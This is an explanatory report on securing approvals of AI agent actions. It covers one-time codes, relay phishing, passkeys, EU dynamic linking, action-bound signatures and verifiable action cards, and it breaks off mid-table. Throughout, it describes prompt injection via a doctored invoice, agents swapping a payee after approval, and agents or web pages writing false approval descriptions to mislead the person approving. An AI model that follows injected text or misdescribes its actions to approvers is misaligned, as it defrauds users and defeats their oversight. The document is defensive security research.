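| Failure in ordinary logins | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal takes over the phone number or intercepts texts in the network | Partly | Texted codes remain exposed, but the thief also needs a suitable agent action to be waiting |
| Malware on the phone reads the code | Fully | The phone is just as vulnerable when an agent makes the request |
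| A linked computer displays the phone's messages | Fully | An agent on that computer can read the code without stealing it |
| An outsider gets into the inbox that receives codes | Fully | The agent may already have access to the inbox |
| One stolen code opens a whole account | Not at all, if the gateway accepts each code for only one request | The code can release only the action that was waiting for it |

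## Can the user be tricked into handing over the code?

A thief who cannot intercept a code can ask the user for it. In relay phishing, an impostor tricks someone into giving up a valid code and passes it on to the real service before it expires. The thief can get the 480 euros this way even if the user's phone number, inbox and authenticator key are all safe.

### Why an impostor can pass on a typed code

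NIST describes phishing as an attempt to fool someone into giving a password, code or other proof of identity to an attacker posing as the real service. A fake page counts however the person reached it, whether through a search engine or a link in an email.

The code passes every check when the impostor submits it to the real bank, because it is correct, recent and unused. A short expiry time does little to prevent this, since software can pass on a code within seconds. The single-use rule doesn't help either, because the impostor uses the code first. If the customer later tries the same code at the real bank, the bank will refuse it, and NIST lets a service warn the customer at that point that an attacker may have already used it.

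One-time codes are vulnerable to phishing because the digits are the same wherever the person types them. NIST does not class any hand-typed code as phishing-resistant, whether a service sent it or a device computed it, because typing a code does not bind it to the session it is meant to authenticate. Under NIST's definition, a phishing-resistant login method must keep valid codes and keys from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. A well-written warning can make people more vigilant, but it can't make a code phishing-resistant by this definition.

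### How common relay phishing is

Criminals who lack the skill to build a relay can now rent one. Tycoon 2FA, a subscription service that started in 2023, sold tools for taking over live login sessions, including those protected by a second factor. According to Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026), by mid-2025 the service accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in a single month. Microsoft links it to an estimated 96,000 victims. A Europol statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Authorities pull plug on Tycoon 2FA phishing-as-a-service platform* cites unauthorized access to nearly 100,000 organizations. The two figures may be the same estimate described differently.

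In March 2026, police from six countries and their industry partners seized 330 domains used by the Tycoon2FA phishing service. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the service kept operating, though Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* describes only a partial recovery.

Other criminals phone, text or email their victims. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes callers who pose as bank staff and talk customers into reading out their one-time codes. The November notice reports more than 5,100 complaints and over $262 million in losses from account takeovers since January. That is more complaints than the bureau's annual report later gave for the whole year, so the two documents presumably classify cases differently. Neither reports how many victims gave away a code.

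Relay phishing is still a small share of all attacks on accounts. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that in Microsoft's data from early 2025, more than 97% of identity attacks were attempts to guess passwords. Relay phishing, login token theft and similar techniques together made up less than 3%. Codes work well against guessing, which helps explain why multi-factor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025).

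That figure is little reassurance to the operator of an agent gateway, because an agent already works with the user's credentials and nobody needs to guess a password. The attacks that matter here are the ones that obtain a valid approval, and those belong to the small remainder.

### What codes stopped in 2019

Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, describe a year-long study by Google and two universities that measured how well Google's extra checks on suspicious logins stopped real attacks. A texted code stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on a phone where the user had already signed in stopped 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks.

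The 96% figure probably overstates how well a texted code would work today. Most bulk campaigns at the time presumably collected only passwords, while some of the targeted attackers Thomas and Moscicki describe also asked for the code. Services such as Tycoon 2FA have since made relaying codes practical for bulk campaigns too.

The research also shows why Google did not require such a check at every login. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when Google asked them to use it. An agent would have the same problem if it needed approval while its user was away from their phone.

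### Can a better message stop people from giving codes away?

Most texted codes come with a sentence or two of explanation. In *Mind your SMSes*, Siadati, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) tested whether changing that wording would make people less likely to forward a code to an attacker. With Google's standard message, the most effective attack succeeded 50% of the time. They then wrote alternative messages and tested them against several kinds of deception. With the most robust wording, the most effective attack succeeded 8% of the time.

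One of the researchers describes what appears to be the same experiment in an article for Information Security Buzz. More than 300 volunteers took part without knowing that it involved phishing by text message. The team sent them requests modeled on real messages from their email provider. Because the volunteers weren't on their guard, the 50% rate is more informative than one from people who knew they were taking a security test.

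Better wording takes a gateway's operator almost no effort, so it is worth having. But an 8% failure rate is high if an attacker can approach thousands of people.

### When people are already expecting a code

An agent's user has often just asked for something that requires a code, so they have less reason to be suspicious of a request for one than someone who wasn't expecting it. Shibayama and Kikuchi, in *Vulnerability Exploiting SMS Push Notifications*, tested people in a similar position at Meiji University in Tokyo. They asked 81 people to sign up for three invented websites and told them beforehand to cancel if they had any doubts. During the third sign-up, participants received a code for resetting their password on the first site, and 55 of them (68%) typed it in instead of cancelling. The paper's text gives an average of 61.7%, which does not match the counts in its tables.

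The researchers varied the message, and the position of the warning seemed to matter more than its presence:

| Warning in the message | People who typed in the wrong code |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 19 |
| Further down, in Japanese | 15 of 19 |
| Further down, in English | 16 of 20 |
| At the top, in English | 10 of 16 |
| At the top, in Japanese | 0 of 7 |

The last result is striking but uncertain, because delivery errors left only seven people in that group. Zero out of seven is still compatible with a true rate of about 35%, though even that would be less than half the rate for a Japanese warning placed further down the message. A gateway's operator could reasonably put the code's purpose first, in the user's own language, and the digits after it.

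Most people who opened the message still typed in the code. Of the 40 who opened it, 27 did so, compared with 22 of the 29 who saw only the notification, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the 26 people who cancelled, the most common reason, given by 11, was that the message named the wrong website. An agent's user would not get that clue, because the message would come from the right gateway.

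### When the agent asks for the code

Suppose the doctored invoice misleads the agent into asking the gateway to pay the thief's account. The gateway sends a genuine code to the user's phone. The agent then asks for the code in its chat, and the user, who is waiting for the payment to go through, types it in.

The chat now works like the phishing page, because it sits between the user and the real service and the agent can submit whatever the user types. But nobody had to lure the user to a fake website, and the thief did not have to be online when the code arrived. The user also can't tell from the wording of the request whether something is wrong, because an agent that has copied the wrong account number may ask for the code in exactly the same words as one that has copied the right one.

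Most of the signs that people learn to look for are therefore missing:

| Usual warning sign | When a misled agent asks for the code |
|---|---|
| The request is unexpected | Disappears, because the user has just asked for a payment |
| The sender or web address is unfamiliar | Disappears, because the chat is the real one |
| The code comes from the wrong service | Disappears, because the real gateway sent it |
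| Genuine services don't ask for codes this way | Disappears if users normally type codes into the chat |
| The message describes something the user didn't request | Remains if the gateway states the details and the user checks them |
| More codes arrive than the task needs | Remains if the agent requests an extra payment, but not if it alters the expected one |

The gateway's operator decides whether users can rely on the fourth sign. The FBI tells bank customers that companies generally do not contact them to ask for a one-time code. Customers can rely on this only as long as real companies don't ask for codes. An operator whose users type codes into the agent's chat every day can't also warn them never to give the agent a code.

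An operator that takes codes only on its own page can and should give that warning. If the agent can open the page, it could enter a code that the user typed into the chat by mistake.

The payment description is a limited safeguard. In the invoice case, only the account number is wrong, and few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart.

Outsiders can exploit approval requests too. Someone who receives several a day may believe a fake one, and an agent might pass on a link to a fake approval page that it found in an email. In a summary of its 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) says malicious link injection made up 52% of the attack activity it observed against AI systems on its Azure cloud service. The figure does not separate out fake approval pages or measure how many people were fooled.

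### How far the experiments apply to agents

The New York and Tokyo experiments measured how often people gave codes to someone posing as their email provider, or to a website they had just joined. Neither involved an AI agent, so the claim that users would give codes to a misled agent at similar rates is an argument by analogy.

The true rate could be higher, because several warning signs are missing and the user already trusts the agent with money. It could also be lower, because a gateway's message can state the exact payment, and people with 480 euros of their own at stake may take more care than volunteers with throwaway accounts.

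This uncertainty greatly affects how well a code protects the user. Suppose again that injected content redirects one invoice payment in 100. If half of users would then hand over the code, the thief succeeds with one payment in 200, so the code has only halved the risk. If 8% would, the thief succeeds with one payment in 1,250. Both rates are far higher than the one in 100,000 for a code that a thief can rarely obtain.

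### How a passkey resists phishing

With a passkey, the user no longer has to judge whether a site is genuine. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, works roughly like this:

1. When the user registers with a site, their device creates a pair of keys for that site's name. It keeps the private key and sends the site the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
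3. The browser passes the challenge to the device's passkey software, together with the name of the site it is actually connected to.
4. The software looks for a key registered for that name. If there is one and the user agrees, usually with a fingerprint or PIN, it uses the private key to sign the challenge.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key.

A look-alike site fails at step 4. It can copy the real site's appearance and forward a genuine challenge, but it has a different name, so the software finds no key for it. The user has no digits to read out or type, and being fooled by the page does no harm.

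NIST calls this verifier name binding. The registered name can be a parent domain, so a passkey for example.com may also work at pay.example.com, but it will not work at example-pay.com. Name binding depends on the certificate system websites use to prove their names, so NIST rates a second technique, channel binding, as more secure. In channel binding, the signature also covers an identifier of the encrypted connection, so an impostor cannot reuse the signature on another connection, even with a fraudulent certificate. NIST accepts both techniques as phishing-resistant.

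Google's 2019 study of real attacks supports the design. No user in it who relied exclusively on security keys, small hardware devices that work on the same principle, fell victim to targeted phishing. A gateway that also accepts a texted code as a backup weakens this protection, because an impostor can ask the user for the code.

Attackers can also get around the cryptography by deceiving people about it. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that used passkeys as the pretext. The attackers gained access to files and email and set up a lasting way to bypass multi-factor authentication. This is another reason for a gateway to guard the registration of new devices.

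People can also log in on a laptop with a passkey on their phone. The phone scans a QR code on the laptop, and the two devices exchange a short-range wireless signal to show that they are near each other. This makes it harder for a distant impostor to get the phone to approve the wrong login. The proximity check does not hinder an agent on the user's own laptop, which may be right next to the phone.

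### The right person, the right site and the wrong payment

Suppose the gateway requires a passkey, and the misled agent asks it to pay the thief. The gateway's real page opens on the user's phone. The site's name is correct, so the passkey works, and the signature shows that someone able to unlock the user's key responded to the gateway at that moment. But in an ordinary passkey login, the signature covers a random challenge and the site's identity. Unless the gateway also ties the payment details to what the passkey signs, the signature is equally valid for a payment to the thief or to the supplier.

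Criminals have exploited a similar gap in ordinary logins. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes a phishing service that abused a login method meant for devices without a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs and printers. The device displays a code, and the user approves the login by entering it in a browser on another device. Nothing ties the code to the session that requested it, as IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) explains. Victims approved the criminal's login by entering the code on a genuine Microsoft page.

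The service compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organizations between February and September 2026. Microsoft then helped take down its infrastructure, and police arrested two people, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*. The page really did belong to Microsoft, so its web address would have looked right to victims who checked it and would also have passed a passkey's check.

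A gateway that has users copy a code from the laptop into its phone app is vulnerable to the same trick, because a misled agent could display the code for the thief's payment.

A customer who has logged in to a bank still has to choose a payee and confirm the transfer. But when an agent has already filled in the payment, the user's response to the gateway may be the last step before the money leaves the account.

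## How can an approval be tied to one exact action?

A compromised agent can use a valid approval for a thief's payment only if that approval works for more than one payment. Action binding prevents this by making the approval depend on the payment details as well as the user's identity. European law has required banks to do this for years when customers pay online.

### The bank rule known as dynamic linking

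The rule is Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in a chapter called *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. It sets four requirements:

- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
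- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

If a customer confirms a 480-euro transfer to a supplier and malware on their laptop then swaps the account number, the code no longer matches the payment, so the bank rejects the transfer.

The regulation leaves the technology open. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code. A bank could accept a random code for only one payment, or compute the code from the payment with a variation on the formula behind counter-based codes:

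code = Truncate(HMAC(K, amount, payee, request number))

The customer's device and the bank each do the calculation with their shared key K. If they use different account numbers, their six-digit codes have only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching. An ordinary authenticator app does not satisfy the rule because its codes don't depend on the payment details.

The payer still has to see what the code is for. *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking*, a question put to the European Banking Authority, describes an arrangement in which a bank texts the amount, some information about the payee and the code in one message, and expects the payer to check the details. Article 5 also requires banks to protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage. Otherwise, malware could show the supplier's name while the customer approved a payment to someone else.

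The rule is looser for batches of payments, where the code has to be specific only to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this means that if someone approved 480 euros for one supplier and 20 for another, the two amounts could be switched and the code would still be valid. An agent that pays a month's invoices at once would need a stricter rule.

A more basic difficulty is that Article 5 assumes the payer has already agreed to a payee when they start the transaction, whereas here the agent fills in the payee. If it copied the thief's account number from the doctored invoice, dynamic linking would tie the code to the thief's account. The rule would stop the agent from changing the account after approval, but someone would still have to notice the wrong account before then.

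### The EU's new payment rules

The EU is replacing the law that the 2018 regulation is based on. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal in November 2025, and the states' ambassadors approved it in April 2026. According to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026), the package includes a Payment Services Regulation that covers strong authentication.

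The Council adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. A few days later, Berryman (2026) wrote in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that "nothing is law yet." A parliamentary committee approved the rules on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). An accompanying directive would give member states 21 months after it enters into force to apply their own measures, according to law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. If the EU publishes the texts early in 2027, that period will end in late 2028. Dynamic linking under the 2018 regulation applies in the meantime.

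The Portugal Brief says that, under the new rules, the check that a payee's name matches the account number would cover every transfer. The doctored invoice combines the supplier's name with the thief's account, so this check would probably produce a warning. The warning should go to the gateway, because a misled agent might ignore it. The gateway could then include it in the approval request.

Under certain conditions, banks would also have 15 business days to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank. The thief in the invoice case never poses as the bank, so the user could not count on this refund.

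### Putting any action into a standard form

An amount and a payee are enough to describe a bank transfer, but an agent may also send emails, delete files or run commands. A change to an email's recipients, CC list, subject or body could do harm, so an approval has to cover every input to the tool.

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up, a passkey gateway that ties each approval to one exact action. They describe it as deliberately conventional, since other designs already do this, and they built it mainly to test what each part contributes.

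The gateway first rewrites the tool call as a record in a standard form. The record contains the tool, the kind of action, every input with its type, every target of the action, the user, the session, and the issue and expiry times. The agent can add an explanation of what it is doing, but the explanation never becomes part of the record.

The standard form is necessary because the same action can be written in many ways. The amounts 480 and 480.00 are equal, for example, but differ when compared as text. The gateway therefore puts fields in a fixed order and writes values in a fixed way. For instance, it converts email addresses to lower case and writes shortened file paths in full. It also rejects inputs not listed in the tool's definition and allows only one amount and one currency per call.

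The more serious mistake in this step is to let two different payments produce the same record, because an approval for one would then work for the other. Letting one payment produce different records is only a nuisance, since the gateway may refuse a legitimate request.

Next, the gateway computes a digest of the record with SHA-256, a standard function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit value. The same record always gives the same digest, and changing a single digit of the account number gives an unrelated one. A compromised agent could choose the details of both the honest payment and the theft, so any two such records with the same digest would let it swap one for the other. The best known general method for finding a matching pair takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

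### Signing the digest with a passkey

In an ordinary passkey login, the user's device signs a random challenge. Agent Step-Up replaces it with a challenge that depends on the action:

challenge = SHA-256(label, action digest, approval number, nonce, permission digest)

The label identifies the purpose of the signature, and the nonce is a value used only once. The permission digest is empty unless the user also agrees to later actions of the same kind. The gateway encodes these parts as named fields because joining them directly could be ambiguous. For example, "12" followed by "3" looks the same as "1" followed by "23".

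The passkey on the phone doesn't need any special features. It signs the challenge as it would for a login, but the signature now commits the user to one action. From the agent's request to the payment, the process runs as follows:

1. The gateway saves the record of the payment and gives the agent only an approval number.
2. The user opens the gateway's page on their phone, which shows a description built from the saved record.
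3. The user agrees with a fingerprint or PIN, and the passkey signs the challenge.
4. The gateway checks the signature, the name of the site and whether the phone verified the user.
5. When the agent comes back with the approval number, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the saved payment.

When the gateway runs the saved payment, it doesn't have to rely on anything the agent sends after approval. If the agent sends the details again and their digest differs from the approved one, the gateway runs nothing.

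All this adds little delay. In 300 runs on a laptop, the gateway typically took 3.5 milliseconds to put a call on hold and 3.4 milliseconds to check an approval, not counting network delays or the time the user needs to decide.

### What happens to a changed account number

Suppose the user has approved a payment of 480 euros to the supplier's real account, and the agent then reads text instructing it to pay the thief. The agent has three obvious options. If it sends the old approval number with the thief's account, the digest doesn't match and the gateway refuses. If it sends only the approval number, the gateway pays the supplier. If it makes a new request for the thief's account, the user has to approve that payment separately.

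Like dynamic linking, a digest doesn't help if the agent copied the thief's account number into the payment before asking for approval. The digest then matches the wrong payment, which passes every check unless the user spots the error.

The effect of some actions can also change while their wording stays the same. A file path may include a link that points to a harmless file when the user approves a deletion and to an important one a minute later. Agent Step-Up follows such links before it computes the digest, if the gateway runs on the machine with the files.

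Santos-Grueiro's more general approach ties authorization to the state of the system as well as the action. Approval to change a program, for example, applies to a specific version of its files. A separate check determines whether the action should happen at that moment, so that untrusted text cannot make the system repeat or reschedule a permitted action.

In 400 test tasks on software projects, this system let no unauthorized action through, and the agents safely completed 231 of the tasks (58%). If the tasks count as independent trials, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.7%. The completion rate matters too, because a system can look secure when its agents get little done.

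### How the study tested binding

Kodathala and colleagues compared nine versions of one gateway, from no approval to the full design. Each weaker version lacked particular protections, so the researchers could attribute differences in results to them. One version used a time-based one-time code. Another used a passkey on a phone but asked the user to approve the agent's whole session instead of one action.

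The main set of tests comprised 27,108 trials across 28 scenarios. In each scenario, a fully compromised agent followed a script that used one technique. A second set combined ordinary tasks with attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for injected content, to make 609 pairs. The researchers replayed the tool calls that the benchmark lists for each task and attack, so no model chose the actions in this set either. They counted an attack as successful only if it appeared in a simulated record of payments and other actions.

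No people took part as approvers. Five programs stood in for them:

| Simulated approver | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Exact | Compares the whole description with what the user's task requires |
| Perceptual | Reads only the main fields and misses some differences |
| Careless | Approves 30% of requests without reading them, and otherwise compares exactly |
| Fatigued | Becomes more likely to approve as requests accumulate |
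| Trusting | Believes the agent's explanation whenever it can see one |

The researchers chose the error rates themselves. For example, they assumed that the perceptual approver misses a change in the first part of an email address 20% of the time and a plainly different web address 5% of the time. They call the exact approver an upper bound because no person would be so thorough. Results that depend on these assumptions show how a design might respond to different kinds of approver, but not how often real users would be fooled.

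### What binding stopped

The results for attacks after approval depend much less on those assumptions, because the simulated user has already decided. Substituting a different action after approval always worked against the time-based code but never against the versions that bound the approval to the action. The same was true when a file link changed after approval.

Approving a whole session with a passkey was no better. Substitution, reuse of an old approval and the changed link all succeeded every time. The user had a phone, a fingerprint or PIN and a phishing-resistant key, but this strong login made no difference because the signature did not cover the action.

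Kodathala and colleagues say they expected this result. A gateway either compares the action with the approval or it doesn't, so the trials are useful mainly as evidence that the software does what its design requires, at least against the scripted techniques. The 100% and 0% figures are not estimates of how often attacks work in practice. An attacker free to try several techniques in turn might find something the scripts missed.

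The test is evidence against codes that work for any action, not against typed codes in general. A random code would also prevent substitution if the gateway accepted it for only one saved payment.

### Standing permissions and small payments

Approving each action separately becomes tedious, so Agent Step-Up lets the user tick "allow similar". This creates a standing permission, a single approval that also covers later actions of the same kind. It deliberately weakens the tie between an approval and one exact action.

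The gateway itself writes the permission, based on the action the user has just approved, and the passkey signs the digests of both. The permission may allow any amount up to a limit, or a short free text, but it always fixes the recipient, account, file path or web address. It also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry time, and works for only one tool in one session. If the user allowed payments similar to the invoice, the agent could pay the same supplier again within the limit, but it couldn't use the permission to pay the thief.

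In the trials, the effect of standing permissions depended on the approver. In one scenario, the agent tried to extend a permission for status emails to a new recipient. With the perceptual approver, the attack succeeded 20% of the time without standing permissions and never with them. With the careless approver, standing permissions raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one thoughtless approval also covered later actions. Standing permissions seem to suit users who read the first request carefully, though the simulation can't measure how many people do.

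Binding also doesn't protect against actions that need no approval. If the gateway requires approval only for payments above 50 euros, an agent could send the thief 480 euros in ten payments of 48. Kodathala and colleagues tested a similar attack with ten payments of $50, which always succeeded when the gateway only checked each payment separately and never succeeded when it also limited the total. The default limit was five actions or $200 in ten minutes, after which the user had to approve again.

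### What the formal proofs establish

Trials can cover only the attacks that somebody thought of, so the researchers also modeled the protocol in Tamarin, the proof program that found the attack on codes relayed through the agent's chat. In the model, the attacker controls the agent completely. The attacker chooses every tool call, sees every signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message. The proofs hold for any number of sessions.

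The researchers ran the same checks on weaker designs, and each failed in its own way:

| Design | The user approved the action that runs | Each approval works at most once | Only the user's decision on an action can get it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Agent Step-Up | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Full design, but approvals are never marked as used | Proved | Attack found | Proved |
| Passkey approval of a whole session | Attack found | Proved | Proved |
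| Passkey approval of a description written by the agent | Attack found | Proved | Attack found |
| One-time code relayed through the agent's chat | Attack found | Proved | Attack found |
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Attack found | Proved | Attack found |

The relayed code fails the tests for binding (the first results column) and independence (the last), but a developer who tested only whether codes could be reused would conclude that it worked.

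The proofs for the full design rest on three assumptions, and Tamarin finds an attack on the design if any one of them is dropped:

- **The user decides from the gateway's description.** If the user relies on the agent's explanation instead, the agent can describe a small payment to a friend while requesting a large one to a thief.
- **Only the user can register the first passkey.** Otherwise, the agent can register its own and approve its own requests.
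- **The gateway's page is honest.** A passkey signs a challenge without displaying it, so a dishonest page could show the user one payment and have the phone sign another.

The first assumption is the hardest to guarantee because it depends on what a person does, which cryptography can't enforce. The model also leaves out free text covered by standing permissions. It represents only the protocol, and the gateway that implements it is about 5,600 lines of software that may contain mistakes the model doesn't.

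Tamarin also proved that anyone with the user's public key can verify that the user's passkey signed a particular digest. A time-based code can't provide this evidence, because the gateway could have computed the code too. If the user and the gateway's operator later disagreed about the 480-euro payment, a signature would help settle whether the user's device had approved it.

But this evidence can also count against an honest user. If the agent's explanation misled the user into approving a payment to the thief's account, the signature is still valid. It proves that the device signed the payment, whether or not the user understood what they were approving.

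### Does the approval need a second device?

One version in the study used no phone or passkey. It showed the same gateway-written description of the action on the computer where the agent ran, and the user confirmed it there. Its results matched those of the full design in 137 of the 140 combinations of 28 scenarios and five simulated approvers, and in every AgentDojo test.

The other three combinations don't show a benefit from the phone either. All three involved using a standing permission beyond what it was meant to cover, and they differed because the version without a phone didn't offer standing permissions.

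Kodathala and colleagues report this as a negative result and attribute it to the design of their trials, which compromised the agent but never the display of the computer it ran on. The description on the laptop was therefore as reliable as the one on the phone, so a second device could add no protection.

They argue for using a phone because malicious code that takes over the laptop could change the description or press the button itself, but would not control a separate phone. A passkey on the phone also produces the signature that a third party can check. They consider a second device worthwhile if the agent's computer may be compromised or if someone may later need evidence of the approval. They haven't tested whether people read a request more carefully on a separate device.

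The result is most relevant to agents that can act only by sending tool calls to a gateway and can't see or control the user's screen. For these agents, a confirmation on the laptop may be enough for routine actions. An agent that operates the whole desktop might be able to click the confirmation button itself, without any malware. Against such an agent, the version without a phone doesn't meet Kodathala and colleagues' definition of independence, even though it did equally well in the trials.

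## Can injected content deceive the person who approves?

Injected content can deceive the approver if the approval card, the description of the pending action that comes with the request, contains text from the agent or from a page it has read. The user relies on this description to decide, so anyone who can influence it can influence the decision. A passkey doesn't help, because a user who has misunderstood a payment will sign it willingly.

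In the invoice case, the agent itself might write the card: "Pay 480 euros to your usual supplier." The model could write this without being told to lie if it has mistaken the thief's account for the supplier's, or the injected content could dictate the wording. The gateway then sends the sentence to the user's phone over a channel the agent can't access, which prevents tampering in transit but doesn't correct a sentence that was already false.

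Web pages can supply false descriptions too. An agent that operates a browser often identifies a button by its label, which the page's author chooses. If a button labeled "Save draft" actually sends money, an approval card that repeats the label will show the user a request to save a draft. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) calls this dialog forging, or "Lies-in-the-Loop". The term also covers cards in which the attacker surrounds the important part with so much harmless text that the user overlooks it.

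### Two ways to compute a description

Irshad and colleagues express the problem in two formulas. In their account, current confirmations compute the description like this:

σ = f(ℓ, m)

Here σ is the description the user sees, ℓ is a label from the web page, and m is text written by the model. An attacker can influence both ℓ and m, so the description can look harmless whatever the action does. They propose this instead:

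σ = g(θ(a), I)

Here a is the pending action, θ(a) is its true parameters (the kind of action, destination, recipient and amount), and I is the instruction the user typed. Under the second formula, an attacker may still be able to change θ(a), for example by getting the agent to propose paying a different account, but the new account then appears in the description, where the approver can see it.

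A card computed this way is a trusted display if it appears on a surface that neither the agent nor a web page can alter. The surface must be protected because an accurate description is useless if a page can draw over it. The card must also be computed this way because protecting the surface achieves little if it displays the agent's own words.

### What you see is what you sign

Electronic signatures raised a similar problem. After the EU adopted a directive on them in 1999, Scheibelhofer (2001) argued in *What You See Is What You Sign* that a signing system must display everything the user is about to sign, in a form they can understand. Ordinary document formats made this difficult because a contract could contain white text on a white background, or a small program that displayed different terms at different times.

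Scheibelhofer's solution was to keep only the content in the document and let a stylesheet signed by a trusted authority determine how it looked. If a ministry issued the stylesheet for sales contracts, for instance, even a contract's author couldn't influence how the contract appeared to the signer. An agent gateway can do the same by using a fixed template to turn the saved record of a payment into the card the approver sees.

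In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue that the what-you-see-is-what-you-sign principle is "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. Scheibelhofer had already conceded that every display is just one view, and asked only that all views of a document convey the same meaning.

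The objection has some force for agents. No one can read the digest behind a passkey's signature, so the user depends on software to describe the action in words, and that description can omit details. If the card gave only the supplier's name and the amount, a payment to the supplier's account and one to the thief's would look identical. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require different records to produce different cards. Their gateway also lists every recipient in the card's title, makes invisible characters visible, and keeps names chosen by the agent separate from the card's own headings.

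### How the Verifiable Action Card works

Irshad and colleagues built their card into a working browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. In one test, the user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button actually sends 5,000 to a stranger. The browser handles it as follows:

1. It marks everything from the page as untrusted before the model reads it.
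2. The model chooses to click "Save draft".
3. Before the click goes through, software outside the model inspects the form behind the button. It finds a transfer, the amount and the stranger's address.
4. Fixed rules determine from the form's structure, whatever the label says, that this action needs approval.
5. The rules compare the action with the user's instruction. They flag it as high-risk if the instruction doesn't mention an outside recipient or the amount, or if the user only asked for information.
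6. The browser displays the card in its own interface, outside the web page, with a warning and with "Deny" as the default.
7. If the user approves, the browser checks the recipient and amount once more as the request leaves, in case the page has changed them.

None of these checks calls a model, so they add almost no delay or cost.

The card appears on the computer where the agent runs, so it is out-of-band only relative to the web page. Irshad and colleagues assume that the computer and the browser's own code are safe. That assumption may not hold if the agent operates the whole desktop.

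*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies a similar idea to customer-service agents. Software separate from the agent writes the confirmation request, using the pending action and current data. Only the exact reply "CONFIRM" counts as approval. A customer who explains why they want to cancel an order, for example, hasn't yet authorized the cancellation.

### Results from 293 trials

Irshad and colleagues tested their card with five models on 24 web pages that they hosted themselves. Thirteen pages contained attacks, and eleven set ordinary tasks, such as sending a message to someone the user had named. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the server received the harmful submission, regardless of what the agent reported.

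| Condition | What the approver sees | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Nothing | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary confirmation | A summary based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | The true action and any warning | 0% | 78% |
| The same card, without marking page text as untrusted | The true action and any warning | 0% | 77% |

An ordinary confirmation interrupted the user about once per ordinary task but stopped very few attacks. The card interrupted the user almost as often and stopped every attack. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference, so the protection came from the checks that ran after the model had made its choice. In a separate set of 40 trials with GPT-4.1, attack success similarly fell from 80% without a gate to 0% with the card.

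The evidence that the card works across models is limited. Two of the five models account for 248 of the 293 trials, and one accounts for only seven. If the researchers divided the trials evenly among the four conditions, and between attacks and ordinary tasks in proportion to the number of pages for each, they tested the full card against only about 40 attacks. Zero successes in 40 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

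### What the zero depends on

The approver in these trials was a short program, and no people took part. With an ordinary confirmation, the program refused only if the summary contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "transfer", that was missing from the user's instruction. With the Verifiable Action Card, it refused every action flagged as high-risk and approved the rest.

This second approver decided by the flag alone and never had to notice a strange recipient or a wrong amount. A browser that blocked every flagged action without asking anyone would have achieved the same 0%. The trials are therefore good evidence that the software can correctly read and flag the actions in these 13 attacks, but they don't measure how a person would respond to the card.

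Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the card presents the true action and its risk. They also write that the approver differs between the two conditions only in the evidence it receives, but by their own description the program's decision rule changed too. The gap between 72% and 0% is therefore not due only to better evidence.

A real person would approve some flagged requests. With the card in place, agents still reached the harmful step in 76% of the attack trials. If a user approved one flagged request in four, up to about 19% of attacks would succeed, which would still be a large improvement on 72%.

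If a user types "pay the invoice from my supplier," the rules would flag the thief's account on the doctored invoice, but they would also flag the supplier's real account on a genuine one, because the instruction contains neither account number. The flag therefore wouldn't distinguish the two. The ordinary tasks in the trials avoided this problem because their recipients and amounts came from the user's instruction or the submission stayed within the same site. This helps explain why the card wrongly blocked none of them.

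Someone who paid ten invoices a month would get ten warnings, nearly all about legitimate payments. Comparing the account with those the user has paid before would be more useful. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway can require approval when a recipient is new. If the payment was meant for a long-standing supplier, a card that reads "You have never paid this account" would be a strong sign of trouble. The same warning would be accurate but uninformative the first time the user paid any new supplier.

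### When the agent misdescribes the action

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of false descriptions in their 609 pairs of ordinary tasks and attacks. In each pair, the agent's text described the action the user wanted while the agent requested the attacker's action. The results depended on which simulated approver read the card:

| Card | Approver that compares the card with the task | Approver that trusts the agent's words |
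|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | 54% of attacks succeeded | 54% |
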